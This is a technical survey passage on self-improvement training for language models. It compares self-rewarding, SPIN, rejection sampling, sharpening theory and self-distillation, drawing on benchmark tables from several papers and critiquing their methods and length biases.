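| GSM8K: relative gap | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 14.3% |
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, the absolute gap shows no clear trend with model size, because larger models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. The relative gap grows with pretraining compute. With written scores, it rose with model size in all six model families in the GSM8K results, except for a dip between Qwen-1.5 4B and 7B.

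Song and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that small models can't improve themselves. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained almost nothing from written verdicts but 3.4 points from the quick one. It may be able to recognize some right answers without being able to write a useful critique. The quick verdict is also riskier. It lowered the accuracy of the 14B Qwen-1.5 model by 5.6 points, while written scores raised it by 1.7. The two kinds of verdict make different mistakes, so combining them can help. The 1.5B Qwen-2 model gained 5.3 points with the quick verdict, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

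On Sudoku, only some of the largest models had a notable gap, though selection nearly tripled accuracy for the 72B Qwen-2 model. Sudoku should be ideal for a self-judge because checking a solution is easier in principle than finding one, but that doesn't help a model that can't check correctly. On trivia, the gap was close to zero at every size. Song and colleagues had expected this, because checking who wrote a book takes the same knowledge as naming the author.

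### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B.

The acceptance example suggests why. If the judge made fresh, independent mistakes each round, the ratio of right to wrong answers would double every time, and accuracy would rise from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. If the judge instead gave the same verdict whenever it saw a particular answer, the only wrong answers left after one round would be ones it accepts, so a second round would remove nothing and accuracy would stay at 57%. Real judges seem closer to the second case. When the larger Qwen-1.5 models judged one answer 64 times, they mostly gave the same verdict.

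Repeated rounds also reduced the variety of the model's answers. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model could no longer solve some questions it used to solve occasionally. This didn't happen when answers were filtered with an answer key, but it did when the 72B model judged the 7B model's answers, so a stronger judge isn't enough to prevent it. If a judge accepts some wrong answers, the model can settle on them.

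In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the slowdown with two equations. They measure the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers (the solver) and about the answers it selects (the verifier). Both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap between them. The solver's falls faster, so the gap shrinks and progress levels off exponentially. For example, if the uncertainties start at 10 and 8 and the solver's falls three times as fast, improvement stops when both reach 7.

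The curves fit their experiments well, but the equations oddly imply that a worse solver can end up better. With the same verifier, if the solver starts at 12 instead of 10, the two meet at 6. The equations describe typical training curves more than they explain them. They also model uncertainty, which can fall while answers stay wrong.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked what training on a self-verdict can provably achieve. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the majority-vote method.) They call the process sharpening, meaning any training that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates highly. For their proofs they chose the simplest possible rating, the log-probability of the whole answer:

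$$r(x,y) = \log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A model's own verdict can improve its answers because a model that writes one token at a time can miss its own most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. Three equally likely answers begin with "A", while a single answer makes up 90% of those that begin with "B". Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces an answer with probability 0.2, although the best answer starting with "B" has probability 0.36. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case. Greedy decoding always finds the top answer once it has more than half the probability, so sharpening only needs to raise its probability above 0.5.

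The main assumption, called coverage, is that the model already produces its top answer reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of 1/p across prompts, where p is the top answer's probability. If p is 5% on every prompt, the average is 20, and 60 samples will include the top answer about 95% of the time. If p is one in a million, reaching the same 95% takes about three million samples, which is impractical. The proofs also assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the distribution training aims for.

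Under these assumptions, SFT on the most probable of N samples produces a model that puts nearly all its probability on the top answer for nearly all prompts. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coverage number. In the worst case, no method that only samples answers and observes their probabilities can do much better.

For preference-style training, Huang and colleagues analyze a variant of DPO that draws two answers per prompt and trains the DPO log-ratio gap to equal the difference between their rewards, while ordinary DPO uses only which answer won. The variant also produces a sharpened model, but the proof requires a stronger form of coverage and a margin, meaning that the top answer must be clearly more probable than any other. SFT needs no margin because picking the better of two nearly tied answers is easy once both are in the batch.

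So these results give no reason to favor training on rejected answers in itself, though they don't prove that it is worse either, since the guarantee may be looser than necessary. Preference-style training has a proven advantage only when the algorithm also explores, which means drawing new answers during training with a bonus for trying different ones. For some simple models, this exploration exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Yuan and colleagues' version of self-rewarding has no such bonus.

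What sharpening implies about new ability is easiest to see in an idealized case. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has strength 1, the best model under the preference-style objective squares every probability and rescales. Repeating this, with each new model's probabilities as the next reward, gives:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
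| Y | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If X is right, sharpening raises accuracy from 50% to 98% with no outside help, but if Y is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 2%. An answer with zero initial probability stays at zero. Sharpening can therefore make a model reliable at something it previously did some of the time, which is very useful in practice, but it can also entrench a mistake that is already the model's most probable answer. The theorems are about the most probable answer. Whether that answer tends to be right is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues found that it often is.

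### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to several rounds and present it as the first rigorous guarantee for self-rewarding. The reward in each round is the current model's log-probability. They bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, after T rounds with n samples each, that share is at most of the order of:

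$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,c}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,q^{\,T-1}}}\right), \qquad q = 1 + \sqrt{n\,c}$$

Here κ₀ is the starting model's coverage number, γ is the margin, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, which a single round can't always do.

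That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. They define c over every round, *including the starting model*, and κ₀ is an average of 1/p for that same model. Since no p is below c, the average can't exceed 1/c, so √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so extra rounds can at best halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes c small, which keeps the first term large however many rounds follow. Defining c over the later rounds alone would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that training had already made the model reasonably confident on every prompt.

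The guarantee also doesn't directly apply to self-rewarding as Yuan and colleagues ran it, because a prompted score can rank a less probable answer above a more probable one. In the table above, Y could overtake X only if this happened. Huang and colleagues note that a prompted score fits their definition of sharpening, but their positive results, like those of Fu and colleagues, are for log-probabilities.

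"Failure" in the theorem means a lack of confidence, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as a success. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds aren't meant to fit an external preference. At most, the theorem helps explain why a model's outputs stabilize, not why GPT-4 and human readers preferred them. SPIN's convergence theorem at least has a target outside the model, the reference answers.

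Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, look for the missing supervision in the relations between a model's answers. They choose one answer to each question so that the answers are jointly as probable as possible. An answer that seems plausible by itself may look unlikely next to the model's answers to related questions. They prove that this optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when some correct labels are available, and that the bound is best when the model's prior closely matches the process that generates the true answers. The supervision thus comes from pretraining, so a model that had learned a consistent set of falsehoods would presumably keep giving false answers. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) also builds on coherence, and shows that one natural worst-case version of the idea can't guarantee improvement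 in general.

### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Newer work has found a gap on some factual questions, despite the near-zero gap on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, through SFT on paraphrased sentences. The models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right one. The two abilities usually converged with more training, but training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition held up better.

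After training on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A model judging its own answers in this state would accept outdated answers.

Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in deployed models. Asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right one 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. At these rates, the acceptance formula implies that 87% of accepted answers would be right, a gap of 37 points. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject. The formula also assumes that the model sometimes produces the right score for each game. Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-training.

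Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough for recall and recognition to converge. That is hard to reconcile with accuracy below 50% for every model, since the models would have to know most of the facts either well or not at all. A difference in method seems at least as likely an explanation. Song and colleagues had base models give one-word verdicts on their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues let instruction-tuned models reason before judging wrong answers that someone else had supplied.

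Some of a model's knowledge doesn't show up in its written verdicts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used three open models to sample 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which answers were right. It ranked answers better than the models' output probabilities did, including the probability of "True" when a model was asked to check an answer. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

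Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest improved accuracy by a relative 12% over greedy decoding. A further 40% gain was unattainable because the samples didn't include the correct answers. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on labeled answers, so it isn't a self-judge.

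### What to expect from the methods

An outside check can add information the model lacks, while a self-judge can only use information the model has but doesn't act on. In the acceptance example, an answer key would accept every right answer and no wrong ones, so the accepted answers would be 100% right instead of 57%. The key also doesn't share the model's blind spots, and it stays useful as long as the model gets a question right sometimes but not always. Gains from a self-judge should stop sooner and be largest on tasks where the model checks answers much better than it writes them.

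The quality of the verdict should matter more than how training uses it, at least without exploration, because SFT and preference-style training both sharpen the model towards the same answers. Neither can help much with a question if the model never samples the right answer. SPIN is the exception because its reference answers can include text the model might never have written.

In practice, self-rewarding rarely relies on the model's judgment alone. Yuan and colleagues' judge, for instance, had already learned from human rankings. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, using outside data in the verification step raised the level at which training leveled off, and the round in which the data arrived made little difference. Training a model to verify its own solutions can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates this with training the model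 to solve problems, which raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7%.

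## The methods compared on the same model and prompts

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model with several of these methods on the same prompts. They found a large difference between two methods that share a self-judge but use its scores differently. This comparison comes close to testing whether the quality of the scores matters more than how training uses them.

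### One start, four methods

The starting model came from SFT on two kinds of data. The first was 5,000 questions with good answers, drawn from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers from many models. The second was 1,871 examples of judging, in which GPT-4o scored UltraFeedback answers. Wang and colleagues kept only the examples where GPT-4o's order matched the dataset's own ratings. (They call those ratings human, but GPT-4 produced them.)

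Four methods then ran for four rounds each, with new prompts every round. The paper implies 4,000 prompts per round in one place and 5,000 in another. For methods that rate candidate answers, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored them using the additive five-point grading prompt from the original self-rewarding work.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
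| Self-judged rejection sampling | Model's own, rated highest | None | SFT |
| SPIN | Reference answer | Model's own, unrated | DPO |
| SPIN-Fair | Reference answer | Model's own, rated lowest | DPO |
| Self-rewarding | Model's own, rated highest | Model's own, rated lowest | DPO |

Wang and colleagues added SPIN-Fair, a variant of SPIN that uses the self-judge. GPT-4o judged all the benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, which normally uses GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores aren't comparable with those from other papers. The table shows each method's score from its best round on each measure.

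| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| SPIN | 6.83% | 8.93% | 4.7 | 5.11 |
| SPIN-Fair | 7.20% | 9.82% | 4.7 | 5.09 |
| Rejection sampling | 7.33% | 9.58% | 6.6 | 5.08 |
| Self-rewarding | 19.69% | 19.92% | 9.4 | 5.74 |

Only self-rewarding clearly improved on the start. Both versions of SPIN stayed below it on Arena-Hard in every round.

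### The filter's share of the gain

On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the starting model won 48 comparisons, rejection sampling 59 and self-rewarding about 158. Rejection sampling, which used the same kind of self-judge only as a filter, raised the win rate by 1.37 percentage points, about a tenth of self-rewarding's 13.73-point gain. Chance alone could easily produce the 11-win difference between rejection sampling and the starting model, so filtering may have had no real effect.

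The share also depends on the measure:

| Measure | Rejection sampling's gain | Self-rewarding's gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, best round | 1.37 | 13.73 | 10% |
| Length-controlled, best round | 0.85 | 11.19 | 8% |
| Arena-Hard, best round | 0.3 | 3.1 | 10% |
| MT-Bench, best round | 0.27 | 0.93 | 29% |
| Win rate, round 1 | 0.75 | 5.03 | 15% |
| Win rate, round 4 | −0.37 | 13.73 | none |

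Round 1 is the cleanest comparison because both methods use the starting model as the judge. In later rounds, each method uses its own newly trained model as the judge, and the two judges may increasingly differ.

The judge picks the chosen answer in both methods, and in self-rewarding it also picks the rejected answer, so its contribution can't be taken to be a tenth of the gain. The other 12.36 points measure the combined effect of preference pairs and DPO with that judge. They also include the effects of some smaller differences, since self-rewarding drops prompts on which the scores tie, and the paper's SFT recipe uses a higher learning rate and more passes over the data than its DPO recipe.

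Nor are pairs and DPO enough by themselves. SPIN-Fair has both, and even rejects answers by the same rule as self-rewarding, but it gained only 1.24 points. The difference between those two methods is the chosen answer:

| Best win rate | SFT on the chosen answer | DPO against the lowest-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: model's own, rated highest | 7.33% | 19.69% |
| Chosen: reference answer | not tested | 7.20% |

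The gain appears only when the model's best answer is trained against its worst, so it can't be cleanly divided among the ingredients. This may be because two answers from the same model share most of their wording and format. DPO subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's, which cancels much of what they share and leaves what made the judge prefer one of them. A reference answer and a model's answer also differ in style, and that difference may outweigh the others.

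Wang and colleagues did not isolate the judge's contribution by running another arm with the same pairs and DPO training, but with the chosen answer picked at random. A large gain from such training would be surprising, because each pair is as likely to push one way as the other, so the first DPO step would cancel out on average. But a cruder rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, would not cancel out, and the experiment doesn't show how much the self-judge improves on a rule like that.

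### Swapping the judge

Wang and colleagues did replace the self-judge with AutoJ, a ready-made judge model that comes in two sizes, and reran self-rewarding with each.

| Judge | Best win rate | Best length-controlled win rate | Best Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.69% | 19.92% | 9.4 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36% | 20.95% | 10.2 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94% | 21.43% | 13.8 |

They describe AutoJ-6B as roughly equal to the self-judge and AutoJ-13B as clearly better. AutoJ-13B leads by 9 points on raw win rate but by only 1.5 points with length controlled, and that smaller lead comes from its third round. In the fourth round, its raw win rate rose again while its length-controlled win rate fell to 19.59%, just under the self-judge's. Most of AutoJ-13B's advantage on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from longer answers. It also led on Arena-Hard, but apparently without that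 benchmark's correction for length and formatting.

With length controlled, changing the judge moved the result by 1 or 2 points, while changing how training used the self-judge's scores moved it by 10 points. This is only weak evidence against the expectation from sharpening theory, because all three judges may be about equally accurate, in which case swapping them couldn't show how much accuracy matters.

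### When chosen and rejected answers converge

Self-rewarding's gains slowed after the second round. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's worst answers improving along with its best, which makes the two answers in each pair hard to tell apart. They had GPT-4o-mini score both answers, and the average gap between their scores shrank about ninefold over the four rounds. The model's last-layer activations for the two answers also became more similar.

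Their explanation of why this slows learning starts from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

Here m is the number inside σ in the DPO loss. The factor 1 − σ(m) scales the step, and the last bracket sets its direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket's length is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. If the representations converge and the constant stays bounded, the bracket shrinks to zero and the model stops learning.

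Two other papers support the general idea. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out a simplified case in which the first step is exactly proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a prompt can't produce a large DPO gradient if preferences between its answers hardly vary.

The argument shows less than the paper's term "collapse" suggests. The constant is different for each pair, and the proof doesn't rule out that it grows. The paper also cites as support that m is near zero when a round begins, but in DPO m starts at zero for every pair, however different the answers are. Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice for language models, rescale gradients, so a smaller gradient needn't slow training unless it is also small relative to the noise. The win rate was also still rising in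 the fourth round. The measurements fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the judge more often picks the wrong answer when the two are nearly equal in quality.

### Taking rejected answers from the past

To keep the answers apart, temporal self-rewarding takes them from different stages of training. A round has four steps:

1. The current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
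2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
3. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
4. DPO on the updated pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the next model.

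Two rounds of the temporal version raised the win rate to 29.44%, the length-controlled rate to 27.94% and the Arena-Hard score to 14.6. Wang and colleagues compare this with four rounds of self-rewarding because both require four DPO runs. According to their algorithm, however, the temporal version generates and scores 50% more answers.

Most of the improvement comes from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, four rounds reached 29.06%:

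| Win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| With rejected answers from the starting model too | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% |

In the first round, the current model is still the starting model, so the change only gives the judge 14 answers to pick the worst from instead of seven, and the two versions score almost the same. Their scores diverge once training has changed the model. With length controlled, the old answers account for 5.8 of the temporal version's 8.0-point lead over self-rewarding, leaving 2.2 points, so the future model may help more than the raw win rate suggests.

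This supports the idea that better contrast helps, but it doesn't show why. Pairing a new answer with an old one makes the label more reliable, because the newer model is usually better. It probably also makes the chosen answer longer than the rejected one in more pairs, since the starting model's answers were the shortest. T-SPIN also gained from training against the starting model's answers.

The temporal version beat plain self-rewarding in length-controlled win rate by 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 5.1 on Mistral-7B and 3.1 on Llama 3.1 70B, but by almost nothing on Llama 3.2 3B. On that last model, the raw win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, while the length-controlled rate stayed at 3.4%.

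Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found much less benefit from contrast. They also trained a Llama 3.1 8B model, but on stored answers that a separate reward model had scored. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and used worse rejected ones, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they improved the chosen answers and kept the gap in scores about the same, it rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

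The two results may be compatible. Pan and colleagues argue that some contrast is necessary but that adding more helps little once there is enough, and the gap in their pairs never came close to zero. They also ran only one round. Over several rounds, a slightly better model writes better chosen answers for the next, so a small advantage can compound.

### What could distort the comparison

Self-rewarding's answers grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters on AlpacaEval, while rejection sampling's reached only 1,406 in its best round. After correcting for length, 11.2 points of the 13.7-point gain remain, so length doesn't explain most of it. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding's answers were shorter than the starting model's in every round, yet they scored higher. Length could matter more in other runs. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports a test of repeated DPO on Mistral-7B in which the raw win rate rose by 4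 points between the first two rounds, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.4.

GPT-4o scored the examples that taught the model to judge and also judged the final benchmarks, an overlap that is harder to correct for. Training on the model's own scores may therefore teach it GPT-4o's particular preferences. Rejection sampling uses the same judge, but if DPO passes on those preferences more strongly, self-rewarding benefits more on the benchmarks.

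Tests that need no judge model show much smaller gains. Self-rewarding raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 22.0% to 23.8% on HumanEval, which means it solved three more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Wang and colleagues give no such results for rejection sampling or SPIN.

Reporting the best of four rounds, chosen on the benchmark itself, makes ineffective methods look better than they are. A win rate near 7% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the best of four independent measurements would on average be about 0.9 points too high. That could account for much of rejection sampling's 1.37-point gain and nearly all of SPIN's 0.87. By the last round, rejection sampling had fallen below the starting model on all four measures. Self-rewarding's gain is too large for this selection bias to matter. However, the comparison uses only one model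 and what appears to be one training run per method.

### Why SPIN did so poorly

SPIN fell below the starting win rate in three of its four rounds, whereas in Chen and colleagues' original experiments it improved the benchmark average every round. The two studies used different benchmarks and different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues made one pass over 4,000 or 5,000 pairs per round, while Chen and colleagues made two passes over 50,000 in their first round, at least 20 times as much training. Wang and colleagues also drew rejected answers only from the current model, unlike the official SPIN code that Alami and colleagues examined.

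Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why SPIN depends so heavily on its reference answers. In SPIN, the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the model. The average of ∇log p over a model's own samples is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

At the start of a round, every pair has the same weight, so the rejected answers cancel out on average, leaving SFT on the reference answers. If the rejected answers are continually redrawn from the current model and β is small, this stays approximately true throughout training, with an added penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rejected answers that a judge picked as the worst don't cancel out, because they aren't ordinary samples.

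Their experiment agrees. With the best of five stored answers as the chosen one, they compared this continually refreshed form of SPIN with plain SFT:

| Length-controlled win rate | Start | SFT | SPIN-like DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2, 4,603 prompts | 12.7% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| UltraFeedback, 41,633 prompts | 12.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% |

Training against the model's own answers added 2 points at most, but the method as a whole gained up to 25 points. SPIN therefore probably failed in the four-way comparison because of its references and the small amount of training, and the 12-point gap between SPIN and self-rewarding shouldn't be taken as a general ranking.

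### Other matched comparisons

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly the same three kinds of pair on Llama 2 7B, using about 3,000 Open Assistant prompts. The judge was a separate copy of the model trained on GPT's evaluations, so it was not strictly a self-judge. The table shows the change in points from the starting model on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

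| Test | SPIN | SPIN, judge picks the rejected answer | Judge picks both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | −0.61 | −0.58 | +0.06 |
| MMLU, five examples | −1.72 | −1.85 | −0.13 |
| BBH, with written reasoning | −1.39 | −1.38 | +0.29 |
| BBH, answer only | −14.9 | −17.69 | −1.58 |

The methods rank in the same order as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and letting a judge pick the rejected answer again failed to fix SPIN's poor results. Here, though, the judged pairs only avoided making the model worse. Yifang Chen and colleagues suspect that SPIN overfitted to the small set of references.

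In mathematics and science, the methods' results are much closer. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) ran self-rewarding and ReST-EM, which filters solutions with an answer key, for two rounds on three models.

| Average over three benchmarks | Start | ReST-EM | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 26.8% | 27.7% |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 22.3% | 24.2% | 25.2% |
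| SciGLM-6B | 33.6% | 33.3% | 33.6% |

Self-rewarding is slightly ahead each time, but two of the three benchmarks are small. With the LLaMA model, it leads by about two questions on each of the small ones and by 0.4 points on MATH. The methods differ in the source of the training signal and perhaps also in the loss, because the paper is ambiguous about how its self-rewarding models were trained. If training on preference pairs helps and a model judging its own answers is less accurate than an answer key, the two effects could roughly cancel.

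Filtering contributes far more than a tenth of the gain in some settings. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), DPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry problems from 31.0% to 37.1%, while rejection-sampling SFT followed by DPO raised it to 42.8%, so the filtering stage supplied about half of the total gain. Skipping that stage reduced the number of preference pairs by only 7%, so the difference did not come from having more pairs. A 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0% gained less than a percentage point from the full procedure.

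Pang and colleagues likewise found that SFT on correct GSM8K solutions, identified with an answer key, raised a model's score from 55.6% to 65.2%. This was more than half the way to the 73.1% reached by one round with preference pairs. By contrast, the top-rated of seven chat answers may be only slightly better than the average one. The one-tenth figure may therefore reflect how little this self-judge's filter improved the training data, as well as how much the rejected answers helped.

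## Filtered against unfiltered self-training

Researchers can measure what a filter contributes by training two copies of the same model, one on the answers that pass the filter and one on raw samples. In theory, the raw samples should teach the model nothing, because their effects cancel on average, as they did for SPIN's rejected answers. But training on raw samples has greatly improved some models and made others worse.

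### Code that nobody checked

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems and used the solutions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They call this simple self-distillation. They did not run the code, and they removed only empty answers and one-line stubs.

The table shows Qwen3-30B-Instruct's results on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that sorts problems by release date. The version 6 set has 131 problems and the version 5 set has 374.

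| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, pass@1 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Version 6, pass@1 on hard problems | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| Version 6, pass@5 | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Version 5, pass@1 | 45.8% | 54.3% |

Five other models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points on version 6.

The cancellation doesn't apply here because the samples didn't follow the model's ordinary probabilities. The sampler used a high temperature of 1.6. It kept only the 20 most probable tokens (top-k), then the smallest set of those that held 80% of their combined probability (top-p). SFT trains the model to reproduce these altered probabilities.

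To explain why that helps, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a small probability. At a fork, such as the first line of a function, several tokens could begin a workable solution. A low temperature is safe at locks but explores too little at forks, while a high temperature explores more at forks but makes errors more likely at locks. Training on truncated samples removes most of the wrong tokens at locks and leaves several good options at forks, so the trained model can explore with less risk of error. Changing only the original model's temperature never got it above 43.5%.

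### Whether the sampling settings act as a filter

Truncation filters tokens rather than answers. In Zhang and colleagues' toy model, training raises the probability of the correct token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, so the chance of getting through all the locks in a three-lock solution rises from 42% to 85%. This works because the model already ranks the right token first. At the locks, the method therefore resembles sharpening, with tokens judged by the model's own probabilities.

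Such a filter should help only where probable answers tend to be right. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that training on a model's own samples seemed to work well on MATH500, a set of competition problems where probability and correctness were correlated, but had mixed results elsewhere.

Truncating the training samples isn't essential. In one stress test, Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and turned truncation off. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish, but the trained model still reached 48.1%, a gain of 5.7 points. Truncation does seem to help, since in a separate sweep with shorter training, the best truncated run reached 49.7%, more than any untruncated run.

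The stress test is also hard to reconcile with the paper's theory. A model that perfectly fitted untruncated samples would behave like the original at a higher temperature, yet no tested temperature brought the original close to 48.1%. Selection may explain some of the difference, because 48.1% is the best result from a grid of checkpoints and temperatures on a 131-problem benchmark. The gain also still depended on truncation at test time.

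The experiment shows that code models can improve without a correctness filter, but it had no filtered run, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding one. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered training for another method of training code models on their own output. Keeping only solutions that passed the tests hardly changed pass@k on held-out problems, although each version was trained only once.

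Unfiltered training on code also had side effects in the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because the model often wrote a block of code instead of a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the same test. The 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about 2 points of their starting scores on most tests outside competitive programming.

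### A self-judge used only as a filter

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether filtering a model's samples by its own verdicts improves on using the raw samples. The method uses these verdicts only for filtering and needs only questions as data. Lee and Liang took the questions from a public collection of mathematics, science and programming problems and discarded the answers.

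The model writes n solutions to each question and puts each one through three checks:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
2. **Factual errors.** It looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty logic.
3. **Correctness.** It judges whether the solution is complete and right.

Each check runs v times, and a solution must pass every time. The first solution to pass becomes the SFT training example for that question.

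Unanimity makes the filter much stricter than a single verdict. Suppose that 40% of solutions are right, as in the earlier acceptance example, and that a right solution passes any one vote 95% of the time and a wrong one 80%. If all votes are independent:

| | v = 1 (3 votes) | v = 5 (15 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 86% | 46% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 51% | 4% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 53% | 90% |
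| Questions with an accepted solution, n = 1 | 65% | 21% |
| Questions with an accepted solution, n = 8 | >99% | 84% |

A strict filter therefore needs many samples per question, or it discards most questions. Real votes aren't independent, so extra votes help less than independent ones would.

Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B with each combination of n and v. The table gives the average gain in points over the starting model on two held-out benchmarks per subject.

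| | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| n = 1, v = 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| n = 4, v = 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| n = 4, v = 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| n = 4, v = 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| n = 8, v = 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| n = 8, v = 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| n = 8, v = 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

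(The paper's abstract gives gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points for the last row, but each of those figures adds two benchmarks together.)

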